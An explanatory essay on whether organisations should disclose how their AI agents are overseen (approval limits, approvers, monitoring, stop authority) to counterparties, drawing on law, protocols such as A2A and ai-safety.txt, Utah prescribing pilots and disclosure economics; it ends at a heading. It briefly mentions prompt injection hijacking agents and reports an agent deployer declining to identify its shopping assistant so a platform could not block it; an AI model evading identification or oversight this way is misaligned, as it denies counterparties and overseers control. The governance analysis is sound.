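# Should organisations disclose how their AI agents are overseen to the organisations those agents deal with?

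## Oversight configurations and the organisations that would read them

An AI agent is software built on a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that plans and takes actions with tools under limited step-by-step human direction. It might search a supplier's catalogue, negotiate the price by message and place the order. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. Other software runs this loop, and an organisation can add checkpoints to that software where the agent stops and waits for a person.

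The deployer is the organisation that runs an agent and sets how people oversee it. A counterparty is another organisation that the agent deals with, either directly or through the counterparty's own agent. Where a vendor operates the agent and a customer puts it to work, Reid and colleagues treat the two as jointly deploying it, so a company that the counterparty never meets may control some of the oversight settings.

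Deployers decide which agent actions need approval, who approves them, what to monitor and who can stop the agent. These settings make up the agent's oversight configuration, and a counterparty normally sees none of them. It is hard to decide whether the deployer should reveal them, in what detail and with what proof. A disclosure can be too vague to inform anyone, it can be impossible to check, and it can give the reader a number to exploit.

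### The parts of a configuration

The approval limit determines which actions, by value or type, a person must approve before the agent proceeds. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes a procurement agent that reorders routine stock by itself. When a supplier proposes a multi-year exclusive contract beyond the agent's threshold, the system holds the recommendation and sends it to the procurement director with the terms, the evidence on the supplier and the rule that triggered the review. The system can also lower the amount that the agent may commit alone if, over a quarter, negotiations with new suppliers repeatedly conflict with confidentiality rules or end in unusually thin margins. A published limit can therefore go out of date. In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue that oversight should vary with the task, with stricter control over irreversible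 actions such as a financial trade or an email to an outsider.

The next element is the approver, usually a named person or role. An outsider would want to know whether this person reads the requests. The DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), a foresight paper from a forum of four UK regulators, recommends clear thresholds for human approval but also warns of "consent fatigue", in which people tire of requests and agree automatically. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) criticises prompts that ask only whether to allow an action, because they don't show the person what authority they are lending. The same paper treats the right number of prompts as an unsolved research problem. If there are too many, people approve them mechanically, and if there are too few, a prompt may arrive after the irreversible step.

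An approval request that nobody answers can wait, lapse, pass to a deputy or go through by default. A deployer that lets unanswered requests go through has an approval limit in name only. For overloaded reviewers, Reid and colleagues suggest capping each person's workload and, above the cap, slowing the system down, pausing low-priority agents or bringing in more reviewers. A deployer still has to choose a default for when an approver is on leave.

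Monitoring can be continuous, periodic or triggered by an event. Logs record the agent's actions and messages so that investigators can reconstruct what happened. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) made an early case for monitoring and logging, arguing that holding anyone accountable requires information about who uses agents, where, why and how.

Stop authority is the power to intervene once the agent is running. According to Reid and colleagues, it includes pausing a workflow, withdrawing access to tools, rolling back actions that have not yet taken effect and forcing a return to manual work. A stop also has to reach any agents that the first agent launched, or they will carry on unsupervised.

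The simplest item in an oversight configuration is a contact for incidents. The DRCF expects that consumers may struggle to work out which organisation to approach when several agents have interacted, and a business counterparty could easily have the same trouble. A contact is probably also the easiest item to disclose and the least sensitive.

### The Gradient Institute's three tiers

Reid and his co-authors work at the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, and wrote their August 2026 report for the Australian government's industry department. They sort deployments by the minimum governance that binds any two agents which interact:

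- Under singular governance one organisation governs every agent, and it trusts them because it knows where they came from.
- Under federated governance several organisations accept a shared framework, which may be an agreement among themselves or the terms of a marketplace. The framework mediates trust.
- In open environments no central authority exists. An agent meets strangers, and the safest working assumption is that any of them may be hostile.

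Disclosure to counterparties becomes an issue in federated and open settings, where Reid and colleagues identify a risk factor they call cross-organisational opacity. A company cannot inspect the design, configuration or running state of another company's agent, and each side's logs, identity records and monitoring stop at its own boundary unless the two companies build a way to connect them.

The report proposes shared monitoring across the whole population of agents, and chooses "not to demand that counterparties be fully inspectable". The monitoring is meant to catch harms that no participant can see from its own position. Price collusion is the clearest case, because several sellers' agents may each learn, without communicating, that undercutting is unprofitable.

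That reasoning is sound for the harms it addresses. Reading a rival's approval limits would not reveal that ten agents' prices are drifting upwards together. The reasoning is weaker for a single deal, where the seller wants to know only whether this agent may sign this order. The report does not rule out this narrower disclosure. A shared agreement can set conditions on how participants configure their agents and require them to pass monitoring data to the framework. According to the report, disclosure is less promising in open environments, where nobody can mandate it and readers can rarely verify it.

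Most companies have not reached this point. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026 and found mainly internal productivity agents and tightly restricted customer-facing ones. One of their live examples is Pactum, whose agents negotiate with suppliers for Walmart within set parameters, but people still negotiate on the suppliers' side.

### A purchase above the limit

In a hypothetical example from the report, a company sends a procurement agent to buy server hardware in an online marketplace where each supplier has a selling agent. The buyer authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000. Server maintenance problems stretch the negotiation over several days. Partway through, a person at the buyer realises that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it in the company's identity and access management system, the software that records who may do what. But the agent checked its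 authority only at the start, so it closes the deal above the corrected limit. The buyer's practical recourse is the marketplace's dispute process.

Reid and colleagues give no final price, so suppose it was $15,000 and the buyer had published its approval limit in a static file. A seller that read the file on the first day would have seen a limit of $20,000 and found nothing wrong. It would have made the same mistake as the buying agent, which checked the limit only once, days too early. The file would have helped only if the buyer had updated it when correcting the limit and the seller had read it again before closing. The correction did not reach even the buyer's own agent in time, so there is little reason to expect that it would have reached a public file.

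A file with only the general rule, that a person approves purchases above a limit, would have remained accurate as a statement of policy throughout but helped nobody, because the fault lay in when the agent checked its limit. The most informative line the buyer could have published was "The agent checks its limit once, at the start", but the buyer probably did not know this. This is a basic weakness of a self-declaration, a statement that a deployer makes about itself and nobody else has checked, because it can contain only what the deployer knows and chooses to include.

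Alternatively, the seller's system can check at closing whether the agent is currently allowed to commit the buyer to $15,000. Here the answer is no, and the seller doesn't need to learn the actual limit. But the check has to go to the buyer's access management system, which held the corrected limit. The buying agent would have answered yes because its copy was outdated.

The report's own remedy makes the buyer responsible: its agent should seek confirmation before the final commitment. The report also proposes a cooling-off period, which the marketplace could provide. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* supports the same approach more generally, because withdrawn authority has to take effect during a task, and a consent screen at the start cannot achieve that.

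A fresh check would not have caught the error if the agents had closed the deal on the first day, before anyone noticed it. The system would have confirmed an amount that the buyer never meant to allow. Some sellers may also prefer not to ask. A supplier with a $15,000 order has some reason to avoid a check that could lose it the order, unless it expects to bear the loss when the buyer objects.

### What a deployer could disclose, and to whom

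The two versions of the buyer's file and the check at closing are different things, though arguments about "disclosing oversight" often treat them as one. It helps to distinguish five such things.

| What the buyer discloses | How it might look in the server purchase | What the seller could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| That oversight exists | "People supervise our purchasing agent" | Almost nothing about this order |
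| Its general rules | "Purchases above a set limit go to the procurement manager" | A large order needs a person's approval, but perhaps this one is too small |
| Its exact settings | "The limit is $10,000" | This order needs approval, if the figure is current |
| Proof for one action | A live answer on this amount, or a signed record that a named person approved this order | Whether the buyer stands behind this order |
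| A record of results | "Reviewers caught 18 of 20 faulty orders that we planted as a test" | How well the reviewers perform in general |

The signed record in the fourth row is an approval receipt. Reid and colleagues say that a signed activity record proves only that the signer has committed to its accuracy, not that the action happened. Similarly, an approval receipt could be genuine even if the approver never read the order.

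Only the record of results is evidence of whether the oversight works. The report suggests measures that could go into one, including how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each, how often they overrule the agent, and how many planted errors they catch. It proposes these for the deployer's internal use. Showing them to outsiders would go beyond that proposal, and a deployer that chose its own test cases could choose easy ones.

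The risks and uses of a disclosure depend as much on who reads it as on what it contains. If a deployer publishes it, rivals and attackers can read it as well as customers, and the deployer cannot make it private again. A counterparty under a confidentiality agreement can ask follow-up questions and write the answers into a contract. An auditor can inspect the settings and logs directly and report a conclusion without the details. Accountants already do something like this in SOC 2 reports, which cover a service organisation's controls and usually go to customers in confidence.

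The remaining reader is another agent. It can check a claim as a deal closes, faster than any person could, but it needs the claim in fixed fields with agreed meanings. Reid and colleagues point out that a field labelled "authorised" can mean different things to two organisations. Their example is a coffee order that one side reads as 18 bags for 7 March and the other as 18 crates for 3 July. Agents are also bad at keeping secrets, because developers train most language models to serve a single user, not to track who may see which information. A deployer that shares its limits in confidence with a supplier may therefore not want the supplier's agent to have access to them.

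### The main positions

*How to Count AIs* (2026) makes the most specific case for public disclosure, proposing a public registry of what each agent may do. An entry could allow an agent to commit its company to obligations up to $10,000, in one market, until a certain date. A counterparty would check the entry in real time, so it would not have to guess at private instructions or rely on what the agent claims. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also call for registration, and argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. They say current protocols can show that an agent exists and has technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority. Neither proposal has a record of use. *How to Count AIs* compares a failed check to a credit card payment above the cardholder's limit, but this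 comparison is a reason not to publish the agent's limit, because a shop learns that the card has failed without learning the cardholder's limit.

Others would share the details only between the parties. Federated governance suits this, since the participants already have an agreement that can set out what each must reveal. Confidentiality keeps a buyer's limits from its rivals, but not from the supplier it is dealing with, which may have the most to gain from knowing them. Reid and colleagues would hide the trigger conditions of certain automatic brakes even from participants in a shared framework, so that the participants' agents cannot game them.

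A deployer could instead provide proof for individual actions and keep its settings private. The report calls the general technique selective disclosure. For example, an agent can certify that it has sufficient funds without revealing the account balance. Several organisations that responded to the DRCF's call for views backed "Know Your Agent" systems, which would verify an agent's identity, intent and permissions. This approach comes closest to what the server seller needed, but it requires working infrastructure on both sides and does not show the seller how carefully the buyer's staff review what they approve.

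The last position is that counterparties need no disclosure. The DRCF paper holds that an agent's autonomy does not remove its organisation's legal responsibilities. On this view, a seller should rely on the buyer's liability and on its own precautions. It can treat every outside agent as untrusted, cap its exposure to any one of them and insist on a cooling-off period before it ships. These precautions work even if the buyer lies about its oversight. But liability is slow, because, as Reid and colleagues observe, neither organisation can reverse a commitment alone once it has passed between them, and disputes run at human or legal speed. The seller may have shipped the servers before the dispute is settled.

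## What deployers already tell counterparties under current law and protocols

Neither the EU AI Act nor US agency law generally requires one business to tell another which agent actions need approval or who gives it. The protocols that agents use to find each other have fields for identity, address and skills, but none for oversight. Deployers that must share such information usually share it with their vendor, a regulator or a person affected by the system.

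### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main rules on oversight cover "high-risk" systems, which include AI in regulated products such as medical devices and AI for listed uses such as hiring, consumer credit scoring and border control. Article 14 requires the provider, the company that develops the system, to design it so that people can interpret its output, override it and stop it. Article 13 requires the provider to describe those oversight measures in its instructions to the deployer, the organisation using the system, but doesn't require the deployer to tell the organisations it deals with how it oversees the system.

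Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. Deployers that find a serious risk or incident must notify the provider and the authorities. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers that use a listed system to help make decisions about individuals must tell those individuals.

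Article 27 of the EU AI Act comes closer to requiring publication. Public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers must assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before they use it. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system, and the organisation must report the results to a regulator. Public bodies must also enter a summary of the findings in an EU database, much of which is public. A supplier to a public body might learn something from that summary, though it need not include the part on oversight.

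None of these lists of recipients includes a business on the other side of a deal. A purchasing agent for server hardware would not normally count as high-risk anyway. The Act originally applied the duties from 2 August 2026, but the amendments known as the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to ordinary agents, and its basic notice duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A supplier's sales manager who gets an email from a buyer's agent should therefore be able to tell that it came from an AI. If the agent messages the supplier's selling agent instead, there is no person to inform. Where notice is required, it covers only the fact that AI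 is involved.

Article 28 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires a company that processes personal data for a client to give the client whatever information is needed to demonstrate compliance, and to allow audits. A client whose contractor uses agents to process customer records could reasonably use this to ask who reviews what the agents do, but a supplier that has merely received an order has no such right.

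### Agency law and hidden limits

Agency law governs what happens when one party acts for another, the principal. The *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential 2006 summary of US law, distinguishes cases where the outsider knows who the principal is, knows only that there is one, or believes that the agent is acting for itself. A contract can bind the principal in all three cases, so US law has no general rule that an agent must reveal whom it represents. English law also recognises undisclosed principals. Under German law, however, a representative ordinarily binds the principal only by acting recognisably in the principal's name.

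Human agents in the US still have a reason to disclose whom they represent, because an agent who hides the principal normally becomes personally liable on the contract. That reason doesn't apply to software, which has no assets and cannot be sued. The Restatement's commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as a legal agent. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. A seller therefore can't assume that a human approved a valid order.

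The doctrine of apparent authority gives deployers a selfish reason to disclose an agent's limits, though the law doesn't oblige them to. If a principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that an agent may make a deal, the principal is bound even if it had privately forbidden the deal. The $15,000 server order, for example, exceeded the buyer's corrected limit. If the buyer had let the same agent place orders of that size before, a limit known only to its own staff would be a poor defence. If it had told the seller about the limit, the seller could hardly claim to have reasonably believed that the agent could exceed it. Courts would have to stretch the doctrine to cover software, but ordinary contract law also tends to hold people to what they appear to have agreed.

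### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself

Private terms can require more than the general law does. Amazon's terms of service require AI agents to identify themselves, for example through a user-agent string, the text a program sends to identify itself when it requests a web page. According to the law firm Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the terms also bar agents from the parts of the site that require a login. Amazon has been in a dispute with Perplexity, an AI search company whose Comet browser has an assistant that can shop inside a user's Amazon account. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) reports that Perplexity declined to use a string that would have let Amazon recognise the assistant and block it.

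Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US law against unauthorised computer access, and a similar Californian law. In March 2026 a district court granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding that it probably needed Amazon's permission even if the account holder had given theirs. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026 and sent the case back, as Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) recounts. The judges reasoned that the user, not Perplexity, accesses Amazon's computers. ZwillGen, another law firm, quotes their description of Perplexity's assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

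The appeal depended on the meaning of "access" in two computer-crime laws, so the ruling does not give agents a right to anonymity. According to Mealey's *9th Circuit Vacates Injunction In Amazon Suit Against Perplexity* (2026), the judges stressed the limits of their holding. Whether Amazon could enforce its identification rule as a contract is a separate question. For now, platforms that want agents to identify themselves have a weaker legal threat than they had in March.

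The case also shows why a deployer might not disclose even its agent's name. Amazon wanted the name partly so that it could refuse the agent. An agent could also comply fully with the rule Amazon was trying to enforce without Amazon learning whether a person confirms each purchase, or at what price the agent stops to ask for approval.

A user-agent string is also easy to fake, since any program can send any text. Web Bot Auth, a set of draft standards led by engineers at Cloudflare and Google, uses a cryptographic signature instead. An agent's operator creates a pair of keys and publishes the public one at a fixed address on its own domain. The agent signs each request with the private key, and the signature covers the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time. The site then fetches the public key and checks the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with the operator's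 private key signed the request, so an impostor who only copies the operator's name will fail the check.

Signed requests help a site identify an agent's operator, but the operator may not be the deployer. When a company uses a vendor's hosted agent, the vendor may sign the requests, so the signature identifies the vendor and perhaps reveals nothing about the customer that set the spending limit. Even when the operator and deployer are the same company, the signature contains no information about approval. The site knows which company to complain to, but has to ask that company for any other information.

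### The A2A agent card, field by field

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open protocol that Google launched in 2025 to let agents from different companies exchange messages and tasks. An agent's operator lists the agent's skills, address and login requirements in a machine-readable file called an agent card. *A2A agent cards*, from specification.website, lists the fields that the current version requires. The examples below are for a hypothetical supplier's selling agent.

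| Field | Required? | What the operator enters |
|---|---|---|
| Name and description | Yes | "Server Sales Agent", "Quotes prices and takes orders for rack servers" |
| Version | Yes | The release number of the agent |
| Supported interfaces | Yes | The addresses where it receives messages, and the protocol format and version at each |
| Capabilities | Yes | Technical features, such as whether it can send progress updates |
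| Default input and output modes | Yes | The formats it accepts and returns, such as plain text |
| Skills | Yes | An identifier, name, description and search tags for each task, such as "quote a price" |
| Provider | No | The name and web address of the organisation behind the agent |
| Documentation and icon links | No | A manual and a logo |
| Security schemes | No | How a caller must log in, for example with an access key |
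| Signatures | No | Cryptographic signatures over the card |

None of these fields covers an approval limit, an approver, monitoring or the power to stop the agent. Even the provider's name is optional. The older layout in Google Cloud's documentation has no oversight field either. This fits the principle of "Opaque Execution" in the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, under which agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification (Release Candidate v1.0)* also lists "human-in-the-loop interactions" as a design aim. A task can therefore wait for a person's input, but the card doesn't show whether anyone will be asked.

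A more awkward problem for the server seller is that the agent making contact reads the card of the agent receiving the request. When a buying agent approaches a supplier, the buyer can read the supplier's card. The supplier wants to know about the buyer's oversight, but it can read a card from the buyer only if the buyer also hosts one and the supplier looks for it.

A deployer could still publish its approval rules on the card. It could write "orders above $10,000 need a manager's approval" in the description, though other agents would have to interpret that as free text. It could also define an extension that puts an oversight statement in fixed fields, but other companies' agents would have to adopt the same extension before they could use it. The reference for one software library, *distri a2a*, includes a structure for such custom extensions. The protocol also lets an operator show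 a fuller card to callers that have logged in, a feature that Storyteq, a software company, documents for its own agents. A deployer could put its general rule on the open card and show the figures only to established partners.

An operator signs a card by running its contents and a private key through an algorithm that produces a short code. A reader with the matching public key can use the code to check that the card has not changed since the holder of the private key signed it, but not that its contents are true. If a supplier signs a card that reads "a manager approves every order" and no manager does, the signature is still valid. The reader also needs separate evidence that the public key belongs to the supplier. A signature does make a false statement harder to disown, which could matter in a lawsuit.

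### Files that describe a website

*The ai-safety.txt Domain AI Safety Declaration* (Fane, 2026), an Internet-Draft from July 2026, proposes a small text file that a website publishes at a fixed address for visiting agents to read. It borrows the idea from robots.txt, the file websites use to tell search engines which pages to leave alone. Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets many internet standards. Fane's is an individual submission that expires on 7 January 2027.

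The file has six fields, all optional. In three of them the site answers true or false:

- whether its content is safe for agents to use
- whether it protects its pages against prompt injection, in which text on a page contains instructions meant to hijack an agent
- whether it shows agents the same content that it shows people.

The remaining fields are a security contact, a link to an outside verification record, and the date of the last verification.

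Fane acknowledges that the site makes every entry itself, so a visiting agent should treat each one as a hint and must not lower its defences because of it. A hostile site can answer "true" throughout. The verification link is meant to help, but the site chooses that too, so the reader has to confirm that the record concerns this site and comes from a verifier the reader trusts. The date is weaker still, because the site enters it and the draft does not define who must have done the verifying or how old a date may be before readers should disregard it. Only the claim that the site shows everyone the same content is easy to test, because an agent can fetch a page twice, once presenting itself as a person's browser, and compare the results.

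All of this concerns whether a site's pages are safe for someone else's agent. A company could truthfully answer "true" three times while its own purchasing agent spent money unsupervised. The format allows extra fields, so the company could add an "Approval-Limit" line, but the draft tells readers to ignore any field they do not recognise.

*AGENTS.TXT* (Cardillo, 2026), a less noticed proposal, mainly describes how a site can list what visiting agents may do there. It also lets an agent's operator publish a file on its own domain stating what the agent does on other companies' platforms, and a platform can link to that file. Deployers can thus describe their agents to counterparties, which neither the A2A card nor ai-safety.txt was built for. But the draft has no field for oversight, and it requires servers to enforce their own restrictions whatever the file contains.

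### A public oversight schedule in Utah

Utah has gone further than any of these formats, because a state agency there waives rules in return for supervision. Nolla Health runs an AI system that prescribes creams and other topical treatments for acne. Its one-year pilot began on 5 October 2026, and ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes how oversight loosens in stages. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before it is issued. The system then issues prescriptions by itself for a stage of 500 patients, and a physician reviews them daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. In KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser says the daily reviews cover the "next approximately 500" patients, so weekly sampling would start at around the 600th patient.

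The legal basis is the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), a contract between the state and Nolla. It binds the company to the oversight methods in its approved proposal, which the parties can amend in writing. Under the contract, the state does not endorse the technology, and Nolla cannot use its terms of service to escape liability for harm. Nolla may give pharmacies only the patient data they need to fill prescriptions or provide the permitted care, but auditors and the state can receive more.

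A pharmacist in Salt Lake City who receives one of these prescriptions can learn from the published schedule that a physician may have approved it in advance, may review it later that day, or may never see it. As in the server purchase, she knows the general rule but not how it applies to this order, because that depends on how many patients came before this one. Nolla reports its patient numbers to the state every month, but the schedule doesn't include the current count. If the pilot has reached weekly sampling, she would also need to know the sample size to judge how likely a review is.

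Nolla could close the gap with little effort. The agreement lets it make factual public statements about the pilot, so it could probably print "approved by a physician before issue" on the prescriptions for which that is true. If a named physician signed the statement, it would be a simple approval receipt.

Utah has published more about some of its other pilots. Legion's AI system renews prescriptions for certain psychiatric drugs, and the Utah Department of Commerce publishes the review schedule and the results Legion must achieve. Physicians review the first 250 requests before they reach a pharmacy and must agree with the AI in more than 98% of cases. They review the next 1,000 afterwards and must agree in more than 99%. Random monthly checks follow. A pharmacist who knows that Legion has reached the monthly checks can infer that the system passed both tests. She can infer less about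 Nolla, which says that clinicians agreed with over 96% of its recommendations before the pilot. Renewing a drug is an easier decision than choosing one, so Legion's and Nolla's percentages are not directly comparable. Agreement is also an imperfect measure, since a tired physician can agree with a mistake.

For a third company, Doctronic, the state even disclosed the current stage of its prescription-renewal pilot. Most members of Utah's medical licensing board had written to object to the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), dated 21 April, said that the pilot was still in its first phase, with a physician approving every renewal. A pharmacist who read it that day would have known that a physician had approved any Doctronic renewal she was asked to fill. The letter would mislead anyone who relied on it after the pilot had entered a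 later phase.

Utah may also define what a company can mean by "reviewed". Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes draft legislation that the state posted on 24 November for its 2027 session. Under the draft, a meaningful review requires a licensed provider to evaluate "the specific output for the specific individual" before it reaches the patient. The approvals for Nolla's first 100 patients could meet that definition, but the physicians' daily and weekly checks could not, because they happen after the patient has the prescription.

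## Economic theory on when a disclosure can be believed

Outside a supervised scheme such as Utah's, any deployer can write "a person reviews our large orders" on its website, even if no one does. Economists have studied claims like this since 1970, mostly using the examples of used cars, job applicants and boxes of fruit. Their models give fairly exact conditions under which a reader should believe such a claim, and claims about oversight often don't meet them.

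### Claims that cost nothing to make

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) considers used cars whose quality only the owner knows. Buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones, so all cars sell at the same price, which reflects their average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and keep them, which lowers the average quality of the cars still for sale and, in turn, the price.

In his numerical example, the cars' values to their owners are evenly spread between 0 and 2, and each car is worth one and a half times as much to buyers as to its owner. Every sale would therefore benefit both sides. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell, so the average car on offer is worth p/2 to its owner and 3p/4 to a buyer. Nobody pays p for something worth 3p/4, so no car sells at any price. This is an extreme case of adverse selection, in which an offer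 mostly attracts the parties the other side least wants to deal with.

Suppose suppliers would waive deposits for purchasing agents if a person reviewed their large orders. If suppliers can't tell which deployers have these reviews, they have to offer every deployer the same middling terms. A careful deployer then pays its reviewers and gets no better terms in return.

The careful deployer can announce that it is careful, but so can a careless one. Economists call a claim cheap talk if it is as easy to make when false as when true. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that cheap talk can still be informative when the two sides' interests are close enough. In equilibrium, where neither side would gain by changing only its own behaviour, the informed side reports a range rather than an exact value, and it can convey more when the two sides' interests are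 closer. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and repaired mistakes in the proof of one of the theorems, but the theorem was correct.

In a simple version, people review some share of a deployer's orders, and a supplier considers every share from 0% to 100% equally likely. The supplier wants an accurate estimate of the share, while the deployer wants the estimate to be 10 percentage points too high. Each party's loss grows with the square of the distance between the estimate and the one it wants. An exact figure would be useless, because the supplier would expect the deployer to inflate it. But the deployer can credibly say whether the share is above or below 30%. The supplier then estimates 65% for "above" and 15% for "below", the midpoints of the two ranges. A deployer at exactly 30% would like an estimate of 40%, which is 25 points from either estimate, so it is indifferent between the two answers.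 Deployers below 30% do better with "below", and those above 30% do better with "above". If the deployer wanted to exaggerate by 25 points or more, the supplier could not believe even a statement this coarse.

A deployer seeking better terms probably wants suppliers to think that people review everything, whatever the truth. If so, suppliers learn nothing from its claims about oversight.

The deployer's and supplier's interests are closer when the supplier will act on the details. If a deployer writes "orders above $10,000 need approval from our procurement manager, so ask for it", a supplier may hold a $15,000 order until the approval arrives. A deployer with no such manager would delay its own purchases by writing this. The specific instruction is therefore more believable than a general claim of oversight, even though publishing either costs nothing.

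### Signals and warranties

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) showed that an employer can learn something from job applicants' education even if it adds nothing to their work. For this to happen, education must take less money or effort for better applicants than for worse ones. Otherwise everyone makes the same choice and the employer can't tell them apart.

In his example, weaker workers (his Group I) produce 1 unit and stronger workers (Group II) produce 2. An amount y of education costs a weaker worker y and a stronger worker y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5, a weaker worker would net 0.5 by meeting it, so he doesn't and earns 1. A stronger worker nets 1.25 and meets it. Any requirement between 1 and 2 separates the groups, but a higher one makes stronger workers spend more on education for the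 same pay. At 1.8, a stronger worker nets only 1.1. If the groups were equally large and nobody could signal, the employer would pay everyone the average output of 1.5, so signalling would leave both groups worse off.

A web page about oversight and a badge that anyone can buy for a fee both fail Spence's test, because they cost a careless deployer no more than a careful one. An offer to produce the approval record for any order the supplier picks is better, because a deployer with real reviewers already has the records and a deployer without them would have to forge some. The difference in cost may be small, though, if software can forge a record in a second. Spence's point about waste also applies, because a deployer that wants to look careful might make managers sign for every order, which would risk the "consent fatigue" that the DRCF warned about.

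Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, argued that sellers whose claims are too costly to check can instead guarantee a result that both sides can observe. For example, a car manufacturer can offer a warranty against breakdowns, which are easy to see even when the quality of the car's construction is hard to verify.

A deployer could similarly offer a supplier a warranty that pays $2,000 for every order the deployer later disowns. If deployers disown 1% of orders with human review and 5% without, the warranty costs a careful deployer an average of $20 an order and a careless one $100. Because the warranty costs the careless deployer more, it passes Spence's test. Grossman's model gives a stronger result, in which sellers of every quality offer a full warranty because buyers rightly suspect anyone who offers less. A fully covered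 buyer doesn't need to know the quality.

This is a good argument that counterparties need no disclosure, but it has limits. Grossman's main model assumes that the buyer cannot affect whether the product fails, whereas a supplier can affect whether an order goes wrong. If the deployer will pay for every mistake, the supplier has less reason to query a strange quantity before shipping. A warranty is also worth only as much as the deployer can pay.

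### When silence looks bad

Grossman also studied claims that buyers can check. Suppose a seller has a box that can hold up to 100 apples, and may leave things out when describing it but may not lie. If the label reads "at least six apples", the buyer can conclude that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a box with no label must be empty. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) proved a similar result for a salesman who can hide facts but not misreport them. The buyer assumes the worst about anything missing, which Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", so the salesman's best strategy is to disclose everything.

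Applied to deployers, the argument is that those that review every large order would say so and prove it. The average among the silent ones would then fall, so deployers that review nine orders in ten would look worse than they are, and they would disclose as well. This would continue until only deployers that review nothing stayed silent. No law would have to require disclosure, because suppliers could assume that a silent deployer reviews nothing. Yet when Dranove and Jin (2010) reviewed the theory and evidence across many markets in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, one of their main questions was why sellers do not disclose in this way.

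The argument depends on claims that readers can verify. Grossman's examples are the weight of a diamond and the number of oranges in a box. He contrasts these with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can easily check because "best" is so vague. An approval limit is more like the diamond's weight, since it is a number in software. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes trusted computers that can certify which program produced an output, though not that the data it received were true. A deployer might therefore prove that its software requests approval above $10,000. The claim that a competent person considers each request is more like the doctor's, and harder to verify.

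Suppliers also can't easily learn from experience whether a deployer really reviews its orders, because most orders are fine either way. With the error rates above, a deployer that reviews its orders has a 90% chance of placing ten faultless orders in a row, and one that doesn't has a 60% chance. A supplier that started with even odds and then received ten faultless orders should put the probability of real review at only about 60%.

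Disclosure also has to be cheap, but audits cost money. A published limit may also help rivals or attackers. Suppose suppliers' trust is worth between nothing and $100,000 a year to a deployer, in proportion to how good its oversight is, with all values equally common, and credible proof costs $20,000. Deployers whose oversight would earn them less than $40,000 will then stay silent. Suppliers treat silent deployers as the average of that group, so staying silent earns a deployer $20,000, which is what a deployer with $40,000 oversight would keep after paying for proof. Silence is still a bad sign, but many silent deployers have some oversight. If the proof cost $50,000, no deployer would buy it.

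Finally, readers have to draw the right conclusion from silence, so they must know that the deployer had something to disclose and a way to disclose it. The company in the server purchase probably did not know that its agent checked its limit only once. A deployer that has never planted faulty orders to test its reviewers has no catch rate to hide. Milgrom (2008), in *What the Seller Won't Tell You*, asks whether sellers will test too little when testing is costly. A deployer that expects an embarrassing result has another reason not to test.

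Current formats make silence even harder to interpret. The A2A agent card has no field for oversight, so a card that doesn't state an approval limit is not evidence of carelessness. A standard field, even an optional one, could change this because a reader could then ask why a deployer had left it blank.

A deployer can also choose which facts to leave out. Milgrom's full-disclosure result requires that the buyer can tell when the seller is withholding something. In a variant where the buyer can take in only a few facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A deployer with a strict approval limit and nobody able to stop the agent at night would publish the limit and omit the lack of night cover. A careful reader would assume that the omitted facts are no better than the worst of the published ones, but a hurried reader might not.

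Suppliers may also disagree about what good oversight is. Hotz and Xiao showed in *Strategic Information Disclosure* (2006) that when products have several attributes and customers want different things, good and bad firms alike may stay silent even if disclosure is free. A company that builds servers to order may want a manager to approve the purchase before it starts work, while one that sells printer paper may prefer an agent that can buy immediately. A deployer that deals with both could keep quiet about its approval rules even if they are good.

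Verifiability seems the least likely of the three assumptions to hold for oversight. A standard field would make silence easier to interpret, and cheaper audits would lead more deployers to disclose, but neither would show whether the approver reads the orders. A later section covers laboratory experiments on how well people interpret silence.

### Mittal's model of agent advertisements

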